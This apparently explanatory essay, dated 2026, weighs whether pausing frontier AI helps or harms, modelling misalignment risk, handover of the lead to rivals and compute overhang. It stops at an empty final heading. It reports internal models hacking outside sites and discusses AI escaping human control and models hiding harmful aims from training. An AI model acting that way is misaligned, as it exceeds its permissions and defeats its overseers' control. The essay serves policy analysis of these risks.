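# When Pausing Frontier AI Does More Harm Than Good: Misalignment Risk, Lost Leadership and Compute Overhang

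## What a pause is and which estimates decide its value

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt, for a set time or until some condition is met, to making the most capable general AI models more capable. Safety research may continue during the pause. The main reason people give for wanting one is misalignment risk, the probability that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and that humans permanently lose control as a result. A pause could lower that risk by giving safety research more time. It could also let a less cautious or authoritarian rival take the lead, and it could let unused computing power build up, which would make later progress more abrupt. People who accept that all three effects exist still disagree about pausing because they disagree about how large each effect is.

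Few heads of AI companies used to want a slowdown. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to support it, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Support for a slowdown grew in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The same month more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. By late September Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all spoken in favour of pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating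 against Catastrophe* (2026).

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, and most of these executives support nothing stronger. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects progress to stay rapid but wants it slower than it could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026); Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes even a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, that it would be best to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Both men think AI could escape human control, but they disagree about how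 much of its lead the United States should give up because of that danger.

Neither Washington nor Beijing shows much interest in a pause. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The White House reached an accord with the AI companies at the end of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

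### Kinds of pause

A pause is unilateral when one company or country stops while its rivals continue, and coordinated when the leading rivals stop together and have some way to check on one another. Nearly all organised support is for coordinated pauses. Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody wants. He cites PauseAI, the biggest activist group in the area, which asks for a treaty that includes China.

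In practice, a pause can be partly coordinated and partly unilateral, or change from one to the other. If every American company stopped under one agreement, the pause would be coordinated among the companies but unilateral towards China. Lifland proposes that the US start with a unilateral pause, to show Beijing it is serious, and make it coordinated if talks succeed. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, the US would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. There have been few real cases, and they were small. The Center for American Progress reports that after the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training their new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened internal safeguards, though neither instituted a formal pause. The companies stopped to fix a known fault, and their halts are little evidence of how a long stop would affect a lead.

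Proposed pauses range from six months, in the 2023 letter, to a delay of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, in the AI Futures Project's plan covered in Axios' *First look* (2026). Some proposals have no end date. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, lasting until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

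When forecasters and activists worried about AI debated pausing in 2023, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway, so the pause would have stopped nothing. The worry about long pauses is that they could become permanent. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, pointed to temporary moratoria that did, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

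The length of a conditional pause depends on how fast safety work moves. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two competing firms, each of which chooses a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. If the stronger firm's capability is a distance $D$ above the threshold, a pause until safety catches up lasts $D/g$. For example, if safety moves at a quarter of full development speed, a firm that is six months of full-speed work above the threshold must stop for two years. Once level with the threshold, it can develop at speed $g$ without adding risk, which is pacing in the strict sense. In the model, $g$ does not depend on whether firms pause, but a real pause may well change it, because alignment researchers learn more when they have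 advanced models to experiment on, and a pause keeps them from getting newer ones.

Pauses also differ in what they stop. The narrower kind halts large training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly had this kind in mind. Governments would ban models that need more training compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and would enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. Smaller models and research into better training methods would stay legal. Because those methods grow more efficient every year, a fixed limit on compute would permit increasingly strong models.

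The wider kind of pause halts all capability research. Semafor reported that in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and China would cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier AI research. This would close the gap left by the narrower kind, but it would be harder to verify, because experiments on small models need few chips and are hard to detect from outside. Neither kind has to restrict inference, the running of existing models, so people could keep using the chatbots they have.

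### Compute, lead and overhang

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how good they are, and how long it can use them. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it.

A pause first puts at risk the leader's lead in models, which is distinct from its lead in compute. The useful measure of a lead in models is catch-up time, which is how long the rival needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. *Pause For Thought* notes that if the leader knows its rival is two years behind, it could in principle stop for 1.9999 years and still finish first. Nobody knows the gap that exactly, so the chance of losing the lead rises gradually as the pause gets longer.

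Catch-up time also differs from the gap on the day the pause begins. A rival one year behind could need more than a year to draw level, because part of its progress is diffusion (what it learns or copies from the leader), and a leader who stops gives it less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this point about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distil (use the outputs of to train their own) and worse algorithms to steal.

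Compute overhang is the computing power, and possibly the better methods, that pile up unused during a pause. In the standard account, given by Astral Codex Ten, AI improves because people find cleverer ways to train it and because chips become faster and cheaper. A pause on training might slightly slow the search for better methods but would not slow the improvement in chips. When the pause ends, companies rush to use the accumulated hardware, and progress that would have come in steps comes in one jump. Gradual progress looks safer because developers can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they face much stronger ones. The argument depends on chipmakers continuing to improve and sell their products during the pause, which a treaty could change, and the size of the effect is an empirical question.

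### Weighing the three effects

No published model provides the following calculation. It is an illustration, about as simple as possible while still including all three effects, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

A future has a value of 1 if the leader builds decisive AI and humans keep control of it, and a value of 0 if humans lose control, whoever built the system. Decisive AI means AI strong enough to settle who is in charge from then on. All other outcomes are valued on the same scale.

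| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Misalignment risk if the leader continues at full speed | 20% |
| $r$ | Share of that risk that the pause removes | 25% |
| $h$ | Catastrophe risk that compute overhang adds | 2% |
| $s$ | The rival's misalignment risk | 30% |
| $v$ | Value of a future that the rival leads successfully | 0.5 |
| $c$ | Cost of waiting | 0 |
| $q$ | Handover probability: the added chance, because of the pause, that the rival reaches decisive AI first | to solve for |

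We assume for simplicity that the leader is certain to finish before the rival if it doesn't pause. The expected value of continuing at full speed is then the chance that nothing goes wrong, $1 - p$.

After a pause the leader's own risk is lower by the share that safety research removes and higher by the overhang:

$$p_1 = p(1 - r) + h$$

With probability $1 - q$ the leader still finishes first, which is worth $1 - p_1$. With probability $q$ the rival does. It keeps control of its AI with probability $1 - s$, and that success is worth only $v$, so this branch is worth $v(1 - s)$. Subtracting the cost of waiting gives the value of pausing:

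$$(1 - q)(1 - p_1) + q\,v(1 - s) - c$$

The pause is harmful when this is less than $1 - p$. Collecting terms gives

$$q\,[(1 - p_1) - v(1 - s)] + c > p - p_1$$

On the right stands the risk reduction that the pause buys, after the overhang has taken its share. The square bracket on the left is what the world loses if the rival finishes first instead of the leader. Multiplied by the chance of that happening, and with the cost of waiting added, it is the price of the pause. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even handover probability:

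$$q^* = \frac{p - p_1 - c}{(1 - p_1) - v(1 - s)}$$

If the overhang adds at least as much risk as safety research removes ($h \geq pr$), the numerator is zero or negative, and the pause gains nothing even without rivals. If the rival is about as careful as the leader and its success would be about as good, the bracket shrinks towards zero and being overtaken hardly matters. The bracket resembles the winner's advantage in game theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states that can race or hold back, finds that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to keep stable. A low $v$, which makes a handover more harmful, may therefore also make the agreement that could prevent one harder to sustain.

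Different kinds of pause change different estimates. Coordination mainly affects $q$. A longer pause tends to raise $r$, but also $q$, $c$ and $h$. If only training runs stop and research continues, better methods accumulate along with chips, so $h$ is probably higher than if both stop.

Some of the simplifications make the pause look better than it is. If the rival already had a chance $q_0$ of winning without a pause, the pause would improve safety only in cases where the leader would have won anyway, and its benefit would shrink from $p - p_1$ to $(1 - q_0)(p - p_1)$. The calculation also holds $s$ fixed. Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to countries that do not pause, which would raise $s$. Safety findings that the leader publishes during the pause could lower it.

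Setting the cost of waiting, $c$, at zero is a strong assumption, because $c$ includes the delay to AI's benefits and to the protection it could give against other dangers. Alexander puts the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50 percent if AI never comes, but he expects those troubles to take generations, so a pause of months would add little to that risk. Existing AI systems are a more immediate concern. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities above the safety threshold keep generating risk during a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies a similar trade-off, defining the value of an extra month as the risk that better safety knowledge removes minus the risk that longer exposure adds. With a takeoff (the transition to far more capable AI) of nine months and a research share of 50 percent, the monthly figures are 11.0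 percent for knowledge and 6.4 percent for exposure. With an 18-month takeoff, they are 10.8 and 2.6 percent. In that model, an extra month reduces risk on balance in both cases, but exposure cancels more than half of the gain in the faster takeoff. A pause that begins when AI systems are already dangerous should therefore have a $c$ above zero.

### A base case

With the table's figures, safety research during the pause removes a quarter of a 20 percent risk, which brings it down to 15 percent. Overhang adds 2 points back:

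$$p_1 = 0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.02 = 0.17$$

The pause has bought 3 percentage points of safety. If the leader still finishes first, the future is worth 0.83. If the rival does, it is worth $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. A handover therefore costs 0.48, and

$$q^* = \frac{0.03}{0.48} = 0.0625$$

or about 6 percent. With a handover probability of 3 percent, pausing is worth about 0.816 against 0.80 for full speed. With one of 10 percent it is worth 0.782, and the leader should have kept going.

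The threshold is low because a handover loses sixteen times what the pause gains. Of the 48 points lost, 13 come from the rival's greater misalignment risk (a 70 percent chance of keeping control instead of 83). The other 35, nearly three quarters of the loss, come from $v$, the judgement that a future under the rival is worth half as much even if its AI stays under control. No safety experiment can settle the value of $v$.

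The other inputs are also disputable, and the threshold changes considerably with them. The 20 percent for $p$ matches the chance Alexander gave in *Pause For Thought* that AI would destroy the world, though other people's figures vary widely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which suggests that $r$ is well above a quarter. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years, which would fit a lower $r$ for a short pause.

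At the break-even point, a 6 percent chance of handover, the pause still makes catastrophe less likely. The average of the leader's 17 percent risk and the rival's 30 percent, weighted by their chances of finishing first, is 17.8 percent, compared with 20 percent at full speed. Someone who cared only about keeping AI under human control would therefore still favour the pause when the chance of handover was well above 6 percent, while someone who also cares who holds that control would stop favouring it at 6 percent.

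## The case for pausing even if the lead is at risk

In the base case, a chance of about 6 percent that a pause would hand over the lead was enough to make pausing harmful. Some people would support a pause even if that chance were much higher, because they think the lead is too short to make AI safe. In their view, protecting the lead mainly determines which country loses control of AI first.

Lifland argues in reply to Amodei that the US lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety needs. He reads Amodei as believing that domestic measures could make the risk very small, although Amodei never says so explicitly. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to give superintelligent AI the aims its developers intend, even if AI speeds up the research. If he is right, the United States could use its whole lead for safety work and still face a large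 risk. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figures are consistent with this, at 75 percent risk at full speed and about 40 percent under domestic rules that keep the US ahead.

He would therefore use the lead to get an agreement, starting with a pause to signal to Beijing. Deals he would accept include Plan A, the joint delay of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and Plan S, a longer halt that the project concedes "might even be better". If talks fail, the fallback is Plan B, in which the US cautiously resumes its own work while trying to slow China down.

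Lifland wants to stop research and development, because stopping training alone achieves little. His group estimates from its modelling that delaying a model's main training run by six weeks while other research continues pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the delay would be slightly longer. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland likes the idea but expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

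The weakest step in the plan is the signal to Beijing, because Chinese leaders could take a pause either as a sign that the US is serious or as a chance to catch up without giving anything in return. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the US must therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions. A pause carries no such threat, and it narrows the gap that Salib expects China to object to by giving up some of the US's bargaining power.

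### A halt by both sides

For Plan S, Lifland points to a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop all work towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

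The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and would require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP. The ban is stricter than a freeze at the 2025 frontier, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory onward.

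Scher and colleagues expect better training methods to weaken any fixed limit on compute, since the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in five years would match one that uses about 240 times as much compute today. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore forbid research into more capable general AI. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

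Scher and colleagues reject milder plans mostly because they think these would gain too little time. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else catches up. A five-year worldwide halt might lower the risk substantially but still not be enough, and governments can end a longer halt early if the safety problem turns out to be easy. They also doubt that AI can do the safety research quickly. Early systems may be too weak, and systems strong enough to solve the problem would increase the risk of a takeover.

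Many safety researchers would rather pause later, when they have stronger models to study and to help with safety work. *Stop AI Now* argues that this plan works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and keep the ability to stop in the meantime. Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and they expect chips to spread and secret facilities to become more likely while governments wait.

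The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues may already be out of date, because it assumes that governments act before AI can do a substantial part of AI research. On that assumption, it controls training and mostly leaves inference alone. Once AI can do that research, Scher and colleagues write, governments would also have to control how people run models, which is more intrusive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI is arguably already in the early stages of speeding up its own development. A treaty signed today would probably have to go further than the 2025 draft.

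Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is less harmful than handing the lead to China, because a halt that holds would not put China ahead of the US. The loss becomes serious if the treaty breaks down and both countries restart from nearly the same place.

### Why a selfish state might stop

*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that even a government that cares only about its own position could have reason to stop. A missile mainly harms the enemy, and the state that built it has to fear only retaliation, but an AI system that escapes control harms the state that built it as well as its rival. The usual comparison with the race for the atomic bomb fails on this point, because the bomb's designers understood how it would work and the danger fell on the target. A superintelligent system could perform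 as well as its developers hoped and still pursue aims that nobody gave it.

The argument depends on how bad losing control is compared with losing the race, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the paper behind the essay, calculates the point at which pausing becomes the better choice. In its two-state game, winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both suffer a harm $L$. A state that races and wins keeps control with probability $k$, set at 0.85, while a state that pauses and still wins always keeps control. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^b$, where $b$ is 1.5 in the paper's main example.

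Let $m$ be the chance that a state loses when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when

$$L \geq \frac{W}{1-k}\,(1 - e^{-b})\,m - 1$$

If the rival races, the state does better by pausing when

$$L \geq \frac{kW}{1-k}\,(e^{b} - 1)\,m - 1$$

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race ($W = 1$). In such a race, an $L$ of 1 means that losing control is worse than losing the race by the same amount that losing the race is worse than winning it.

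| State | Smallest $L$ at which it pauses if the rival pauses | Smallest $L$ at which it pauses if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90 percent chance of winning | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rival with a 10 percent chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two equal states with an $L$ of 5 would each pause if they trusted the other to pause, and race otherwise. A clear leader, by contrast, pauses when $L$ is only between 1 and 3.7, even though it knows that the rival will race. The paper calls this situation Subversion. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 67 percent, so the handover probability is 23 percent, almost four times the break-even value in the base case. It also lowers the chance that someone loses control from 15 to 5 percent, and an entirely selfish leader would accept that trade.

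This result depends heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all of the pausing state's risk. In the base case, a pause removed only a quarter of that risk. With that figure and nothing else in the model changed, the 90 percent leader would not pause alone until $L$ reached about 7. Someone who expects loss of control to mean extinction might still put $L$ that high, but governments apparently don't. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven takes current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still care more about winning than about the danger, though it thinks their perception of the danger is growing.

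### Against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against the opposite policy, speeding up to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. People who favour racing expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control over everyone else.

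The argument works by changing the payoffs in a simple game. At the start, two states that both hold back get 3 each and two that both race get 2 each. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make three changes:

- They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because speed raises several separate risks. Better alignment research would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but it would not by itself prevent deliberate misuse or a war started to stop a rival from getting AGI. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer who cannot afford to stop.
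- They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. A small lead may not give a decisive advantage, and a rival that falls behind can steal models or sabotage data centres.
- They raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would make everyone safer.

The game is now a stag hunt, in which each state does best by holding back as long as the other does too. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. Even in the final version, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, but would get 1 by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They note that extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, which could reverse the order of those two payoffs.

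Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. They saw little sign in 2025 that China was pursuing AGI at all costs. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues likewise wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They add that a race could lead to war by accident. Because governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win. The US could also lose the race.

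These are good reasons not to accelerate, but weaker reasons to pause. A country can decline to race and still develop AI at a moderate speed, so anyone convinced by the argument could equally well support pacing.

### Seventy percent against fifty

Some supporters of a long pause argue from expected value. Suppose that superintelligence built by 2034 has a 50 percent chance of going well, and that waiting until 2100 raises the chance to 70 percent. Billions of people would die of cancer and old age during the wait. Supporters count this terrible loss as only 1 percent of the value of a good outcome, because they measure it against the whole future. The expected value of waiting is then $0.70 \times 0.99 = 0.693$, compared with 0.50 for going ahead.

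The comparison assumes that everyone waits. To test it, suppose that a rival which carries on has the same 50 percent chance of keeping control, and that its success is worth half as much, as in the base case. A future that the rival reaches first is then worth 0.25, and the break-even handover probability is

$$q^* = \frac{0.693 - 0.50}{0.693 - 0.25} \approx 0.44$$

This is far above 6 percent and would justify considerable risk. But a country that stopped alone until 2100 would face a handover probability close to 100 percent, because its rival would need months or years to catch up and would have 66 years to do so. The pause would then be worth about 0.25, half as much as going ahead. Only countries that stop together, or one with a lead of many decades, could get the 20-point gain.

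A unilateral pause that fits within a real lead gains much less. If the 20 points built up evenly over the 66 years, six months would add about 0.15 points. The first months may well be worth more than later ones, but the comparison is not evidence of that.

It also leaves out every other danger before 2100. Even with no rival, waiting would be the worse choice if there were more than a 28 percent chance that something else would ruin the future in that time and that AI would have prevented it. Alexander's estimate of more than 50 percent per century would come to at least 37 percent over 66 years if the danger were spread evenly. His figure includes severe decline, from which people might recover, so it doesn't prove that waiting is worse, but it does show that treating such a long wait as nearly harmless is a substantial assumption.

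### The estimates behind the position

The case for a coordinated halt depends on few of the disputed estimates. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough for one. If the handover probability is close to zero, a halt that removes half of that risk is worthwhile as long as compute overhang and the harm from waiting add up to less than 5 percentage points. How bad a Chinese-led future would be then matters little, so people who disagree completely about China can support the same treaty, but they have to believe it would hold.

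If misalignment risk is the same 10 percent, the case for a unilateral pause is much harder to make. Even if the pause removed all of that risk and created no overhang, the break-even handover probability would be about 15 percent with the base-case figures for the rival. Someone who would accept a higher handover probability has to think that misalignment risk is well above 10 percent, or that the rival's success would be nearly as good as the leader's. In the 70-against-50 example, if the rival's success were worth just as much as the leader's, a handover would leave the world with the same 50 percent chance it had before, so a pause could do no harm however likely the handover.

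Lifland's plan also depends on how much a pause raises the chance of an agreement, which the base case leaves out. With the 70-against-50 figures, an agreement gains 0.193 and a handover loses 0.25. To offset each percentage point of handover risk, the pause must raise the chance of an agreement by about 1.3 points. An opening pause that carried a 2 percent risk of handover would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a long agreement by 3 percentage points, even if researchers learned nothing from it. If Chinese leaders instead saw the pause as a chance to catch up and bargained harder, it would be worthwhile only if safety researchers could achieve enough in those few months.

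## The case for keeping the lead and not pausing

The best-known argument against pausing is that China would use any pause to catch up, as senior American officials expect. Other opponents think a pause would make AI more dangerous even if no rival gained from it, and some fear the powers that governments would need to enforce a long pause. These arguments depend on different estimates, so a person can reject one and still accept the rest.

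### If the United States stops and China does not

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday, 12 September 2026. When reporters asked President Trump about it the next day, he answered that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said that the people raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday he called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, and wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this.

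Other officials take the danger more seriously. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wants safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but rules out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance questions why AI companies are asking for regulation, but also wants rules that address the risks while keeping the US ahead. Anyone who accepts that AI is dangerous but opposes a pause for this reason must think that a pause is fairly likely to hand the lead to China, or that losing the lead would be very bad.

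Johnson also says that companies are free to slow down on their own. Superville and Tang report that David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told company leaders they could avoid building superintelligence by simply agreeing not to. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the US competes. If they all stopped voluntarily, the country would lose as much of its lead as if Congress had ordered them to. The companies may not even be free to make such an agreement, since Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

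The most prominent dissenter in the industry is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 18 September he told CBS News that the industry should go as fast as it can, irrespective of anyone else, and that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with his advice a few weeks earlier that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Even if Huang is right about 2030, misalignment risk could be high after that, and a pause now might lower it. He also says companies should never ship a product before it is ready, but that rule would not have prevented the July incidents, because the models that hacked outside sites were internal.

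Huang has suggested that the labs' alarm over AI-driven hacking is also a sales pitch. Hsiao (2026) notes in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang has an interest of his own, since Nvidia sells the labs their chips. Neither side's motives help much in estimating the risk.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, tries to explain how the lead would be lost. He sees two ways to win, either reaching superintelligence first or supplying the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan calls for tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have already downloaded. China is ahead in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

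The open-weight argument is about conditions on release, since a pause in building stronger models would still let American companies publish the weights of the ones they have. Download counts are also a poor measure of how close a country is to decisive AI, so they are weak evidence about the handover probability. They matter more to someone who worries about commercial and diplomatic influence.

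A mutual slowdown by the United States and China, the usual reply to these arguments, would probably not be easy. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, said on television that weekend that Chinese developers face the same problem and that mutual slowing "should be easy". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think both American camps want to contain China. If China's leaders agree with them, an American slowdown will not earn much trust by itself. However, the same experts call for more coordination between the major economies, and Trump's unsourced remark about Xi is weak evidence that China would refuse.

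### A closer race leaves less room for caution

A unilateral pause could do harm even if the leader still finished first. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, made this argument in an online forum discussion of pause advocacy. The closer the race is when AI becomes very capable, the less time either country has for alignment, and the harder it is to stop when stopping would help most. A country that pauses early uses up some of its lead while the models are still fairly safe, and may then have to hurry through the dangerous period.

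If Shulman is right, a shorter lead increases the leader's own misalignment risk, much as compute overhang does. The base case in the first section leaves this effect out, because it assumes that a pause either loses the lead or does no harm to the leader's position in the race.

Shulman compares a unilateral pause to nuclear disarmament. He favours international agreements to reduce arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons at once, because Russia and China could then extort its members and the risk of nuclear war would remain. A partial cut can be a good gesture of goodwill, since a small arsenal is still enough to deter an attack, but he thinks giving up a lead in AI would sacrifice far more. He supports agreements between governments that limit AI companies on both sides, and thinks campaigners should ask for those instead of a national pause.

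The comparison between pausing AI and NATO disarming is imperfect because a misaligned AI system, unlike a missile, also endangers the country that built it. NATO would gain little safety by disarming alone, while a country that paused AI alone would at least avoid causing an accident, though it could still suffer from one its rival caused.

Another participant in the discussion described three ways in which a unilateral pause might not tighten the race:

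- The rival might gain such a commanding lead that it had more time for caution than either country had before.
- The rival might feel less need to hurry and pause as well.
- The rival might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips.

Shulman thought the first two were less likely than a tighter race. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close, with most of the rival's slowdown coming early, when it matters less. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, considers copying more important. She thinks even a unilateral American pause would make the world safer, because other countries would take longer to reach the same insights on their own. They disagree about how fast insights spread, which researchers can measure at least roughly.

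Shulman also warned against intermediate goals that make a global agreement only slightly more likely and leave the world much worse off if no agreement comes. Lifland's opening pause would be such a goal if it barely improved the chance of a deal with China.

### Belrose on feedback and sudden progress

In 2023 Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely regardless of what rivals did during it. Engineers almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt. They watch how it behaves, correct it and look again. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped alignment researchers from doing this with any stronger model.

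Belrose took the years before 2020 as evidence of what a pause would bring. Alignment researchers then had no general AI system to study, so they wrote theory and ran small experiments, and she thought very little of this work had proved useful. The methods that later worked often improved capabilities too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, turned erratic text generators into helpful assistants. If safety and capability research overlap this much, a government cannot halt capability research without also slowing safety research.

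Belrose's other worry was compute overhang. She thought that nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in capability, which leave developers without well-tested models strong enough to help align the next one. Proposals for a pause mostly left chip development unrestricted, and the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 15 percent more computing power after a six-month pause, 16 times as much after ten years, and 256 times as much after twenty. Lifting the pause gradually would soften the jump, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage it.

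Belrose was also optimistic about alignment itself. Developers can read and rewrite the connections in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. In training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each connection so that the model scores better. She expected it to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would use up resources without improving the score. This only works if hidden aims put the model at a disadvantage in training. If a hidden aim produced the same answers as an honest one and used few extra resources, the algorithm would have almost nothing to correct.

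Several of Belrose's assumptions no longer hold. Researchers now have models far stronger than GPT-4 to study during a pause, so the years before 2020, when they had nothing comparable, are a poor guide to what they would do with the time. She also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, but Stanciuc reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was saying that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Finally, she expected progress to stay gradual if nobody interfered. But if AI is already starting to speed up its own development, as Rendall and colleagues think, sudden jumps may come even without a pause.

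One of her predictions has held up. She expected existing models to keep getting stronger during a pause, because cheaper chips would let them try many ideas and check their work before answering. Companies now sell models that reason at length in this way, so halting training alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable.

The main reply to Belrose is that a pause gives researchers more time with existing models and takes away only newer ones. Her argument is strongest if most dangerous faults appear only in stronger models, because researchers would then learn little by waiting. If current models already have these faults, a pause could be very useful.

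### A pause that governments cannot end

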